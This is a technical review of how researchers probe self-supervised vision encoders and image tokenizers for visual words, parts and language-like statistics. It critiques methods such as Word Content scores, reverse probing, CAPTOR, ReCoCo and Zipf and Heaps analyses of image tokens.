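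For the extended study, 40 volunteers rated 20 visual words on six features drawn from the theory of David Marr, a British vision scientist. Marr proposed that the visual system builds a description of a scene in three stages. The first, the primal sketch, records changes in brightness, edges, colours and textures in the flat image. The second, the 2.5D sketch, describes visible surfaces, and the third is a three-dimensional model of the objects. The researchers took brightness, colour, texture and lines from the first stage, two-dimensional shape from the second, and three-dimensional form from the third. According to these ratings, the networks best encoded words characterised by lines and forms.

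The ratings describe how superpixels look to people, so a high rating for form does not mean that a network computes anything like Marr's three-dimensional model. A bias towards lines may also be compatible with a bias towards patterned textures, since spokes and zebra stripes are non-uniform textures made of lines. A volunteer who can choose only "texture" will describe them differently from one who can also choose "lines". The two studies also tested different words. Five good words and five bad ones, or even 20 rated words, are a small sample for inferring a general bias, and the results do little to settle the wider dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape.

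### Removing a word from the features

Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues (2022) tested whether classification depends on the visual words that a probe detects. In *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?*, they removed visual words from the features and measured how much worse the networks then classified images.

The method erases the information a linear probe uses. Suppose the probe for "spokes" multiplies a two-number feature by the weights (0.6, 0.8). For an image with the feature (2, 1), it gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the feature leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as it does for every image treated this way. A second probe may still detect spokes along another direction, so the method repeats the training and removal until no linear probe does better than chance. It then trains a new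 ImageNet classifier on the modified features.

In this study, 97 volunteers collectively rated the 50 words from 1 to 7 on each of Marr's six features. For each feature, the researchers then removed the five highest-rated words. The table shows the resulting fall in top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses. The means were calculated for this report from the four networks' values.

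| Feature of the removed words | MoCo v1 | SimCLR v2 | BYOL | SwAV | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3.09 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 2.20 | 2.82 |
| Colour | 4.27 | 2.44 | 3.37 | 2.94 | 3.26 |
| Texture | 3.84 | 1.60 | 2.35 | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| Lines | 4.04 | 1.68 | 2.75 | 1.85 | 2.58 |
| Shape | 2.98 | 2.51 | 2.36 | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| Form | 4.73 | 2.51 | 3.49 | 2.09 | 3.21 |

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues emphasise that removing three-dimensional forms does more damage than removing textures, which is true on average. They also write that every network except MoCo v1 is least sensitive to the removal of textures. But in their results, SwAV loses least from the removal of two-dimensional shape, and for BYOL the gap between texture and shape is only 0.01 of a percentage point. Averaged over the four networks, removing two-dimensional shape does the least damage.

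The size of the fall correlates only weakly with how well the Word Content probe detects the same word, with correlations ranging from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1. In SimCLR v2 and BYOL, for example, the probe detects lines and forms about equally well, but removing forms hurts classification much more than removing lines. This is good evidence that Word Content scores do not measure what a network's features contribute to classification.

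The drops in accuracy also need a baseline. Erasing a word removes several directions from the features, and erasing the same number of random directions would probably lower accuracy somewhat too. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of a two- or three-point drop is specific to the word.

### Words chosen by a network that learned from labels

The vocabulary depended on human labels, although the networks being tested were trained without them. GoogLeNet was trained on labels, ACE clustered superpixels within labelled classes, and TCAV kept the clusters that supported those labels.

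The use of GoogLeNet is probably the least serious of the three. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared a contrastive network with a supervised one of the same design on simple images. They found that the two networks' features were similar in the intermediate layers and diverged rapidly in the last few. Since mixed4c is an intermediate layer, its features may resemble those that a self-supervised network would learn.

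The clustering and filtering by class are a more serious problem. If "spokes" appears mainly in photographs of bicycles, a probe can predict it by recognising a bicycle, even if the features contain nothing about spokes as a separate part. A good Word Content score would then be just another indirect measure of how well the network classifies images. This should affect the extended study's merged words less than the first study's 100, but the merged words also came from clusters selected with TCAV.

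Comparing images within one class would separate the two explanations. Some bicycle photographs show the spokes and others hide them behind a rider or a basket, and a network with information about parts should distinguish them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a control that could be adapted here. Its probes predict whether a state taken from a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a problem. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the controls in all 50 cases. For visual words, the equivalent would be to shuffle the "spokes" labels among bicycle photographs only.

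A low Word Content score may also reflect the choice of GoogLeNet. SwAV may organise images around units that GoogLeNet lacks, and this difference would be scored as missing knowledge. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) instead clusters a network's own features and tests whether human labels predict the clusters.

### Control tasks

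The scores also don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the network's features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language. In their main example, a probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a network's features for that word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

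A linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo has learned about grammar, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words.

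Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network. The linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on its features and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows little benefit from ELMo's training. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on memorised word identities.

Visual probing uses linear probes, which were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. But a linear probe still scored 71.2 per cent on random labels there, so linear probes also need a control. Basaj and colleagues balanced the altered and unaltered images, corrected for rare labels, and took the words from a network outside the comparison. They did not report scores for an untrained ResNet-50 or for random labels. The extended study cites Hewitt and Liang's paper but reports no control task.

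A researcher could easily build a control for Word Content by assigning the extended study's 6,000 clusters at random to 50 groups of 120, instead of merging similar clusters into 50 words. One false word might combine zebra stripes, banana skin and church doors. The same probes would predict which false words each image contains. If real words scored 0.80 and false ones 0.78, the features would hold enough detail to identify individual pieces, but the grouping into visual words would hardly matter. If the false words scored 0.55, the networks would seem to share some of the vocabulary's organisation.

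*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has only one label. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, and the task looks little like real language. This objection is weaker for visual words, because GoogLeNet processes each superpixel alone and the program assigns it to the nearest word, whatever surrounds it in the photograph. In these studies, no visual word changes its label with context as "love" does, so real and random labels would have the same form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

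### Seams in the altered images

Odd Man Out needs a different control. A pasted superpixel keeps the lighting, sharpness and colour balance of its source image, and leaves a visible seam around its edge. An unaltered photograph has no such mismatches or seams, so a probe that detects seams would score well without any information about whether tiger fur belongs on a brick wall.

Two observations by Basaj and colleagues suggest this. SimCLR v2 did well on alterations that people notice easily, and worse on blended ones that left large areas of texture and colour undisturbed. They also found that the choice of pasted visual word had no substantial effect, and concluded that the extent of the alteration mattered more. If the features encoded meaning, we would expect fur on a wall to stand out more than stone. The extended study's close and far versions test this directly, but its scores all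 lie between 0.82 and 0.88, so the results for the two versions can't differ much.

The remedy is to alter both sets of images. In one set, the program would replace a piece of brick with fur, and in the other, with brick from a different photograph. Both sets would have seams, but only the first would have something out of place. Without this comparison, even the higher scores in the extended study show only that tampering can be detected from the features.

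### Newer encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on encoders from 2025 and 2026, such as DINOv3, although researchers have probed newer networks for other properties. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) compares a wide range of frozen networks, from older methods such as Jigsaw and RotNet to DINO, selected for their similar training set-ups. The networks in the comparison of MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV were not selected this way.

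Anyone who repeats the visual-word tests on a vision transformer will also have to decide where in the network to read the features. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, with 18 sets of labelled images. They compared the last layer's output, where researchers usually probe, with other points inside the network. Probing at the best point raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the last layer's output. In 64.8 per cent of the 270 combinations of encoder and image set, the best point was inside a layer's small feedforward network, just after the non-linear step. The final output of any layer was best in only 5.9 per cent.

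Those probes predicted class labels from transformer encoders, so their figures do not apply directly to visual words in ResNet-50. But the first study's Word Content scores range only from 0.761 to 0.800, and all come from a single layer. Grigg and colleagues found that the last few layers of a contrastive network fit its training objective closely, so SwAV's low score might reflect the choice of layer as much as what the network had learned.

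## Visual words clustered inside a trained network

The visual probing studies took their words from GoogLeNet and looked for them in other networks. Researchers can also cluster the features of the network they want to study. The clusters are evidence about that network, provided they match something that k-means was not given, such as the parts of a car or the terms in a caption.

In 2017 Jianyu Wang, Alan Yuille and colleagues took a convolutional network trained to classify photographs and clustered its intermediate features on pictures of vehicles. They called the clusters "visual concepts". They also annotated parts of the vehicles, such as wheels and windows, and tested how well the clusters detected them. The clusters did fairly well, although the network had been trained without part labels. Classifiers trained on the part annotations did better. The researchers then combined votes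 from several visual concepts to locate a part. When much of the vehicle was hidden, this method outperformed even deep networks.

### A second network that predicts the words

In *Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words*, Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) used clusters of one network's features to train another. The first network, RotNet, had learned without labels by predicting how far a photograph had been rotated. For ImageNet, they ran k-means on RotNet's features to get 20,000 visual words, then listed the words that occur in each photograph. The second network, BoWNet, started from random weights. It received a cropped and recoloured version of each photograph, sometimes with a patch of another photograph pasted in, and learned to predict the words of the original. If the crop has removed a bicycle's front wheel, BoWNet has to predict the wheel's words from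 the rest of the picture.

BoWNet learned better features than RotNet, the network that supplied its visual words. On MiniImageNet, a small set of ImageNet classes, a linear classifier reached 52.3 per cent accuracy with RotNet's features and 65.0 per cent with BoWNet's. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, BoWNet reached 71.5 per cent, while a rival method that predicted one cluster for the whole image instead of a list of words reached 65.4 per cent. Giving BoWNet a separate word list for each quarter of the image, which adds rough information about position, did not improve accuracy (71.3 per cent).

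These gains don't show that RotNet's clusters were meaningful, because Gidaris and colleagues also got large gains when they started from a network with random weights. They trained four times in all, each time using words taken from the latest network, beginning with the untrained one. The final network scored 61.5 per cent on MiniImageNet, well above RotNet and not far below the 66.0 per cent reached in three rounds starting from RotNet's words. A network can evidently learn a good deal by predicting words that start out as little more than groups of similar colours and textures.

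### Describing a cluster with human labels

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* tests the clusters more directly, by predicting the network's cluster from human labels. This is called a reverse probe because an ordinary probe predicts a human label from the network's features. The paper clusters whole photographs, so its clusters are kinds of image rather than visual words, but the same test would work for image pieces.

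Suppose a network places red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four tight groups at the corners of a square, with the two red groups at opposite corners. No straight line separates red from blue, so the network has no direction for "red" and a linear probe for colour fails. A reverse probe still succeeds, because colour and shape together identify each group exactly.

The score is the mutual information between the cluster *C* and the labels *Y*:

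$$I(C; Y) = H(C) - H(C \mid Y)$$

*H(C)* is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before we know its labels, and *H(C | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. With four equally common clusters, *H(C)* is 2 bits. The label "square" leaves two possible clusters, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so shape alone provides 1 bit, and shape and colour together provide 2. The researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty with a linear classifier on held-out images, then normalise the result.

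The probe tests whether a cluster can be described, because a set of labels that reliably picks out one cluster is a description of it. The result depends on which labels are available. One network had two clusters that both matched the ImageNet label "French horn", and a probe could separate them only after the researchers added labels such as "person", since some of the photographs showed a player. Their labels were ImageNet's 1,000 classes plus the outputs of classifiers for objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other properties.

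The table gives results for eight ResNet-50 networks, each with 1,000 clusters. When a network has several versions, the table shows the one with the highest reverse probing score.

| Network | Linear accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.50 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 74.3 | 70.85 |
| BYOL | 74.4 | 70.48 |
| SwAV | 73.9 | 69.18 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.73 |
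| SimCLR | 69.7 | 65.63 |
| MoCo v1 | 60.6 | 55.94 |

The order roughly follows classification accuracy, but DINO, the most accurate of the eight, comes sixth. OBoW, a successor to BoWNet, is level with MoCo v3 on this score, though MoCo v3 does better on the paper's other measures. The network's design also matters a great deal. When DINO trains a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, its score rises to 81.46, well above every score in the table.

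SwAV scores far above MoCo v1 here, although it had the lowest Word Content score in the first visual probing study. This fits the suspicion that GoogLeNet's vocabulary put SwAV at a disadvantage in that study, but the two tests use different units, so the comparison doesn't confirm it.

A high score mostly means that the clusters resemble ImageNet's classes. For MoCo v3, those classes alone give a score of 67.69, and adding scene labels raises it by 0.32. For MoCo v1, the classes alone give 47.70, and scene labels add 2.92. A network that grouped photographs by camera angle would score badly, even if its groups were consistent, because none of the labels describes camera angle.

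### Naming visual words from captions

*CAPTOR* again uses pieces of images, but with captions instead of labels. For ordinary photographs, it uses DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer and the predecessor of DINOv3. It divides each of 15,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. K-means clusters the patch features into 640 visual words, and *CAPTOR* then represents each image by the fraction of its patches that belong to each word.

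The score linking caption term *t* to visual word *k* is

$$s_t[k] = \frac{\bar{v}_k(\text{images that mention } t) - \bar{v}_k(\text{other images})}{\delta_k}$$

where $\bar{v}_k$ is the word's average share in a group of images and $\delta_k$ is the standard deviation of its share across all images. Here is an invented collection of six images and one visual word, which mostly covers fur.

| Caption | Share of the fur word |
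|---|---|
| A dog asleep on a rug | 0.35 |
| A dog chasing a ball | 0.20 |
| Two children with a dog | 0.20 |
| A woman in a winter coat | 0.10 |
| A plate of fruit | 0.05 |
| A bus at a stop | 0.00 |

The average share is 0.25 in the three images whose descriptions mention a dog and 0.05 in the others, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation across all six is about 0.115, so the score for "dog" is 0.20 / 0.115, or about 1.73.

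The shuffled-caption control shows whether 1.73 is larger than chance would produce. For each term, *CAPTOR* recalculates the scores with 200 random sets of images, each as large as the set whose captions mention the term. For each random set, it records the largest score in either direction across all the visual words, because a few of the hundreds of noisy scores will be large by chance. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima.

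Three images can be chosen from the six in the invented collection in 20 ways. Two of these choices, the three dog images and the three without a dog, give a score of 1.73 in one direction or the other. Ten per cent of random choices therefore do as well as the real captions, so the threshold is also 1.73 and "dog" fails to beat it. No term mentioned in three of the six images could pass, however well its visual word separated them.

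The control is a stronger test with 15,000 images. The score for "person" is 0.631, more than ten times its threshold of 0.060. "Handbag" appears in only 34 captions and has a higher score, 3.57, but its threshold is also higher, at 1.85. All 78 object terms with at least 25 captions scored above their thresholds. Some visual words occur almost exclusively with one object term. The visual word most strongly linked to "cat" fills on average 7.1 per cent of an image whose caption mentions a cat and 0.006 per cent of other images.

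Passing the shuffled-caption control shows that a term and a visual word are associated in these photographs. The control doesn't change the encoder, so it doesn't show how much of the association depends on DINOv2's training. Measuring that would require the same scores from an untrained vision transformer.

### How well the names fit

To label a new image, *CAPTOR* finds each patch's visual word, divides each term's score for that word by the term's threshold, and gives the patch the term with the highest result. Without the division, rare terms such as "handbag" would be chosen too often. The results below are given as mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that both the method and the annotators assigned to a class divided by the area that either of them assigned to it, averaged over classes.

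| Test images | *CAPTOR* | ProxyCLIP | Talk2DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, objects only | 0.565 | 0.502 | 0.566 |
| Pascal VOC, objects only | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.570 |
| COCO-Object, background included | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.439 |

ProxyCLIP and Talk2DINO both use the text encoder of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. *CAPTOR* smooths its scores across similar patches, and ProxyCLIP and Talk2DINO get the same smoothing except on Pascal VOC. With its own settings, Talk2DINO reaches 0.588 on COCO.

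A linear probe trained on the object labels is a better comparison for our question. It scored 0.587 on COCO with the same frozen features, so visual words and caption counts recover nearly everything that a supervised linear classifier could. The words don't account for all of this, because smoothing uses the original features to decide which patches are alike. In a simpler version with 1,280 words, smoothing alone raised the score from 0.400 to 0.483.

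The evidence from pathology is more striking, because *CAPTOR* did better than methods that use a text encoder trained for the field. It clustered the features of UNI, a model trained only on images of tissue slides, and named the clusters with captions from medical figures. On slides from 62 breast cancer patients, it scored an mIoU of 0.456, compared with 0.324 for the best method that compared patches directly with text encoded by CONCH, a pathology model trained with captions. UNI's features had therefore separated kinds of breast tissue that pathologists also distinguish.

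In a further test on CONCH, the method of naming the visual words made little difference. The score was 0.495 when CONCH's text encoder was used to name them and 0.497 when caption counts were used. Both scores were far above the 0.337 of the best method without visual words, so the advantage came from the grouping and the smoothing.

### Training on mixtures of patches

*ReCoCo* (Gutiérrez, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues, 2026) builds something like visual words into the training itself. It starts from iBOT, a self-supervised vision transformer that learns a fixed number of vectors, called prototypes, along with its other parameters. For each image patch, iBOT outputs a probability for each prototype. A prototype works much like a visual word, except that one patch can belong partly to several.

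ReCoCo takes two overlapping crops of a photograph and finds the patches that lie wholly inside the shared region. It averages their probabilities separately in each crop:

$$h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} q_p$$

Here *P* is the set of patches and $q_p$ is the list of prototype probabilities for patch *p*. The average *h* is the region's "composition", and training makes the two crops' compositions agree. Suppose the region shows a dog on a lawn and covers four patches in one crop, one clearly fur and three clearly grass. Its composition is 25 per cent fur and 75 per cent grass. In a closer crop it covers 16 patches, four of fur and 12 of grass, which gives the same composition. The method doesn't need to match individual patches between the crops.

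A composition in this sense is a mixture that doesn't record where the fur and the grass are, so it has none of the structure of a compositional hierarchy. It is also the same whether half the patches in a region are fur and half are grass, or every patch is assigned half to fur and half to grass. iBOT's original training task, predicting hidden patches, reduces this second problem by encouraging a definite assignment for each patch.

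Because ReCoCo starts from an already trained iBOT network, Gutiérrez and colleagues also trained iBOT for 200 more passes through the training images without the new objective.

| Test (%) | iBOT | iBOT, trained longer | ReCoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling Pascal VOC patches by nearest neighbours (mIoU) | 49.7 | 51.0 | 64.3 |
| Labelling Pascal VOC patches with a linear probe (mIoU) | 58.0 | 59.3 | 68.8 |
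| Classifying ImageNet photographs by nearest neighbours | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Matching points between objects | 29.6 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Longer training explains little of the improvement in patch labelling, but the choice of what to average matters. In shorter runs, averaging the prototype probabilities gave 61.8 on the first test, while averaging the features gave 49.8, probably because an average of fur features and grass features may resemble neither.

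The change also appeared when the researchers sorted Pascal VOC patches into 500 groups with k-means and gave each group the object class it fitted best: iBOT scored 33.0 and ReCoCo 64.8. In pictures of the prototypes, iBOT's assignments change from patch to patch within one object, while ReCoCo covers an object with one or two prototypes, which recur on other objects of the same class. ReCoCo's prototypes thus correspond more closely to whole objects than to parts. That would also explain why ReCoCo is worse at matching points between objects, which depends on differences within an object, such as between an ear and a paw.

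A vision model can perform well without clusters that resemble words. The two networks classify ImageNet photographs about equally well, but their patch features group very differently.

### Whether the clusters are stable

K-means starts from random centres, so a second run on the same features can give different words. Reverse probing scores hardly change, with a standard deviation of mostly 0.1 or less, on the scale used above, over five clusterings of each network. *CAPTOR* varies more on breast tissue. Four vocabularies of 80 words, built the same way from different random starts, scored between 0.429 and 0.514, so the method combines all four.

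Vocabularies with similar scores can still contain different words. On COCO, *CAPTOR* also makes four vocabularies of 640 words and labels each patch with its word in all four. If the vocabularies grouped the patches identically, there would be 640 combinations. There are 178,828, and 83 per cent of them occur in three images or fewer. Many of these combinations may come from patches near a boundary between words, and the count doesn't show what share of patches they cover. Still, a researcher who calls word 212 "the wheel word" should check that a similar word appears in the next run.

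Vocabulary size has a different effect in each domain. On COCO, more words kept helping:

| Visual words | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 1,920 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.556 | 0.561 |

On breast tissue, the score on the validation patients rose from 0.429 with 40 visual words to 0.452 with 80, then fell to 0.429 with 320. The tissue test has five terms to tell apart, compared with 78 in COCO. The best vocabulary size therefore depends on the task as well as the encoder, and it isn't a count of the concepts a network has learned.

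Stability across models is harder to judge, because *CAPTOR* compares encoders by their scores and doesn't match their clusters one to one. On breast tissue, with the same captions, CONCH scored 0.521, UNI 0.456 and Phikon, another encoder that learned only from slides, 0.299. With 40 words, Phikon put most of the stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour, into a single word that had almost no association with any caption term. The encoders evidently don't share one vocabulary of tissue, but the scores don't show which words they have in common.

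### A name is not a use

Captions mention things that occur together, so a visual word can get the name of something that often appears near the object it shows. *CAPTOR* labels 55 per cent of microwave patches "oven", because the two are usually in the same kitchen, and it labels some snow "skis" and some water "surfboard". In lung tissue, with CONCH's features, it labels 48 per cent of the stroma around tumours "tumor". The network's visual words do separate stroma from tumour there, but the stroma gets the wrong name because pathologists' captions use "tumor" for the whole lesion.

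*CAPTOR* can reduce such mistakes by estimating all terms together, so that each term gets credit only for what the others cannot explain. The resulting names still reflect only correlations between captions and clusters. In a version with 1,280 words, joint estimation raised the share of microwave patches labelled correctly from 25 to 34 per cent, but slightly lowered the overall score on COCO.

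Finding visual words in a network's features does not show that the network uses them. *CAPTOR* makes its 640 words by running k-means on DINOv2's output, so DINOv2 itself never computes them. ReCoCo comes closer, since its training objective acts directly on the prototype probabilities. But a small additional network, the projection head, computes those probabilities, and the patch-labelling tests use features from before the projection head.

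Testing whether the network uses a visual word would require changing the features and measuring the effect, as Oleszkiewicz and colleagues did. For the snow that *CAPTOR* labels "skis", a researcher could erase the snow word at an intermediate layer of DINOv2 and check whether the final features of the skis change more than they do after erasing an equally large random component.

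## Image tokens compared with natural languages

Some image generators and chatbots represent pictures with a fixed vocabulary as they run, whereas DINOv2 never computes the visual words that *CAPTOR* finds in its features. A tokenizer, like the one in *BEiT*, turns each image into a list of integer codes, or image tokens, and a transformer then processes the list much as it would process text. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists behave like sentences by comparing five tokenizers with captions in 36 languages. The paper's tables support only some of the claims in its abstract.

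### How a tokenizer makes a sequence

All five tokenizers descend from the VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder), which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small square of the image. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from those entries. Training adjusts the networks and the codebook together so that the rebuilt image resembles the original.

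An image tokenizer assigns each feature to the nearest codebook entry, the same rule that assigns features to visual words. But the codebook is trained to reconstruct pixels, and that objective doesn't reward a code for representing a wheel. A red car door and a blue one need different codes, while brown fur and a brown sofa may share one.

The tokenizer of Chameleon, Meta's model for mixed text and images, turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens drawn from 8,192 codes. Chan and colleagues make a sequence by reading the grid of tokens row by row from the top left. In a 32 × 32 grid, the token directly below another comes 32 places later. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing the reading order substantially alters the accuracy of three designs for long sequences, Longformer, Transformer-XL and Mamba.

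### Zipf's law

Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. In general form,

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s}$$

where *r* is the rank and *s* is close to 1 for words. A smaller *s* means that common and rare words differ less in frequency.

Chan and colleagues fitted such curves to single tokens and to runs of up to seven consecutive tokens. They report an exponent α and discuss it as if a larger value meant a steeper rank curve. But their fitting software normally estimates a different exponent, that of the distribution of the frequencies themselves. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same software and gives the conversion α = 1 + 1/*s*, under which a larger α means a flatter curve. The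 last two columns below apply this conversion to the reported averages.

| Tokens in a run | α, text | α, images | *s*, text | *s*, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 4.43 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.57 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 2.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 2.35 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The converted values agree with the plots, in which single image tokens occur at fairly even rates. With *s* = 0.30, the hundredth most common token would occur about a quarter as often as the most common one. Chan and colleagues write that longer runs of words follow steeper curves and longer runs of image tokens follow flatter ones, but if α is the software's usual exponent, the conversion reverses both trends.

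According to the abstract, visual languages "adhere to Zipfian distributions". The results show that single tokens do not, and that the fit is reasonable only for runs of three or more tokens. The paper compares single tokens to words, so the abstract's claim fails for the most important unit.

Even a good fit to Zipf's law would be weak evidence of language. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that a generalised form of the law follows from assuming that every short string of symbols is equally probable, an assumption unrelated to meaning. In *Three Laws of Statistical Linguistics Emerging in images*, Tsai, Wang and colleagues (2025) got Zipf curves from nine photographs. They treated each filter of VGG-19, an older image classifier, as a word and counted the pixels to which it responded strongly. The curves still fitted well (R² above 0.94) after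 the researchers added noise to the photographs or blurred them.

### Vocabulary growth

Heaps' law describes how the number of different words, *V*, grows with the length of a text, *N*:

$$V(N) = K N^{\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With β = 0.5, a text four times as long has only twice as many different words. Chan and colleagues plotted the number of different tokens against the number of images seen, using XM-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages. The caption vocabularies kept growing, but more and more slowly. Nearly the whole image-token vocabulary appeared within the first 100 images, which they describe as a higher rate of "token innovation".

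Much of this difference comes from counting images instead of tokens. A hundred images give 102,400 Chameleon tokens, while the Spanish captions for a hundred images contain roughly 2,400 words. According to the paper's compression data, Chameleon's tokenizer used at most 4,096 of its 8,192 codes, so each code in use would appear at least 25 times on average in a hundred images. Codes drawn at random would fill the vocabulary about as quickly.

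A codebook is also a closed list. Once all its codes have appeared, no new ones can appear, whereas a language can always add a word. Pairs and longer runs of tokens are a better comparison because far more combinations are possible. The number of different runs grew almost in proportion to the number of images, with little of the slowing that Heaps' law predicts, at least when a program read the tokens in rows.

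### Entropy and Huffman coding

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the next token is when we know only how often each token occurs. Huffman coding uses these frequencies to give common tokens short codes and rare ones long codes. Suppose four tokens make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a sequence. A fixed-length code needs 2 bits for each. Huffman coding gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75, which saves 12.5 per cent. Huffman coding would save nothing if all four were equally common.

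Huffman coding reduced the size of the first 500,000 tokens of each collection by an average of 2.9 per cent for image tokens and 34.9 per cent for words. Tokens from LlamaGen's tokenizer were almost incompressible, at 0.18 per cent on COCO, and those from Chameleon's were the most compressible, at 5.86 per cent. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) found a similar gap between words and the tokens that programs use to compress speech.

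Chan and colleagues take the low figure of 2.9 per cent as a sign that images share little structure and that a non-trivial grammar of tokens is unlikely. But Huffman coding of single tokens ignores their order. A chessboard has equal numbers of black and white squares, so the method saves nothing on it, even though one short rule generates the whole pattern. The figure shows only that the tokenizers use their codes evenly, as one would want from a codebook built to carry as much detail as possible.

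They repeated the test on pairs of tokens, which do depend on order, and saved 3.2 per cent for images and 16.9 per cent for text. The sample was too small for the image figure to mean much, because almost every pair occurred only once and there was almost no repetition to detect. The maximum entropy for a sample of 500,000 pairs is 18.93 bits, reached when every pair is different, and LlamaGen's pairs had an entropy of 18.92 bits.

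### The same laws applied to speech

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole set of tests on newer image tokenizers. Park and colleagues, who include David Chan, applied the frequency tests to 13 speech tokenizers. They used recordings of one English speaker, of many English speakers, and of one person speaking Japanese, Korean and English, then repeated all the tests with added noise.

The choice of recordings made almost no difference to the statistics. It accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in entropy, while the type of tokenizer accounted for 55 per cent. Image tokens show the same pattern. The entropy of Chameleon's tokens lies between 11.20 and 11.27 bits on all five image collections that Chan and colleagues used, while the five tokenizers range from 8.76 to 13.95 bits on COCO alone. These statistics mostly reflect the tokenizer and reveal little about the recordings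 or images it encodes.

Park and colleagues also discard any fit in which more than 90 per cent of the runs are different from one another, because the software then reports a misleadingly good match. Chan and colleagues apply no such rule and observe that longer runs of image tokens are often unique. Some of their better Zipf fits for longer runs may therefore be artefacts.

The later paper calls all 13 speech tokenizers "language-like", meaning that their tokens follow a power law and their vocabularies grow at a slowing rate. The definition does not cover meaning or grammar. The paper also credits Chan and colleagues with showing Zipf-like and Heaps-like behaviour in image tokens, but their single-token results contradict the Zipf-like claim and their growth curves contradict the Heaps-like one.

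### Whether a token stands for a part

To find out what the tokens represent, Chan and colleagues used SPIN, a set of 10,387 photographs with labels for whole objects, 34 kinds of part and 203 kinds of sub-part. They counted how often each token occurred in images with each label and calculated two main scores.

Part purity, which resembles the purity score for patch clusters, is the probability of a token's most common label, averaged over tokens. Normalized mutual information is the percentage of uncertainty about the label that knowing the token removes. It equals the measure used in reverse probing divided by the uncertainty of the labels.

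| Tokenizer | Purity: whole | Part | Sub-part | Information: whole | Part | Sub-part | Tokens per code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 160 |
| Stable Diffusion, 64-pixel crop | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 320 |
| Chameleon | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2,600 |
| VQGAN trained on ImageNet | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5,200 |
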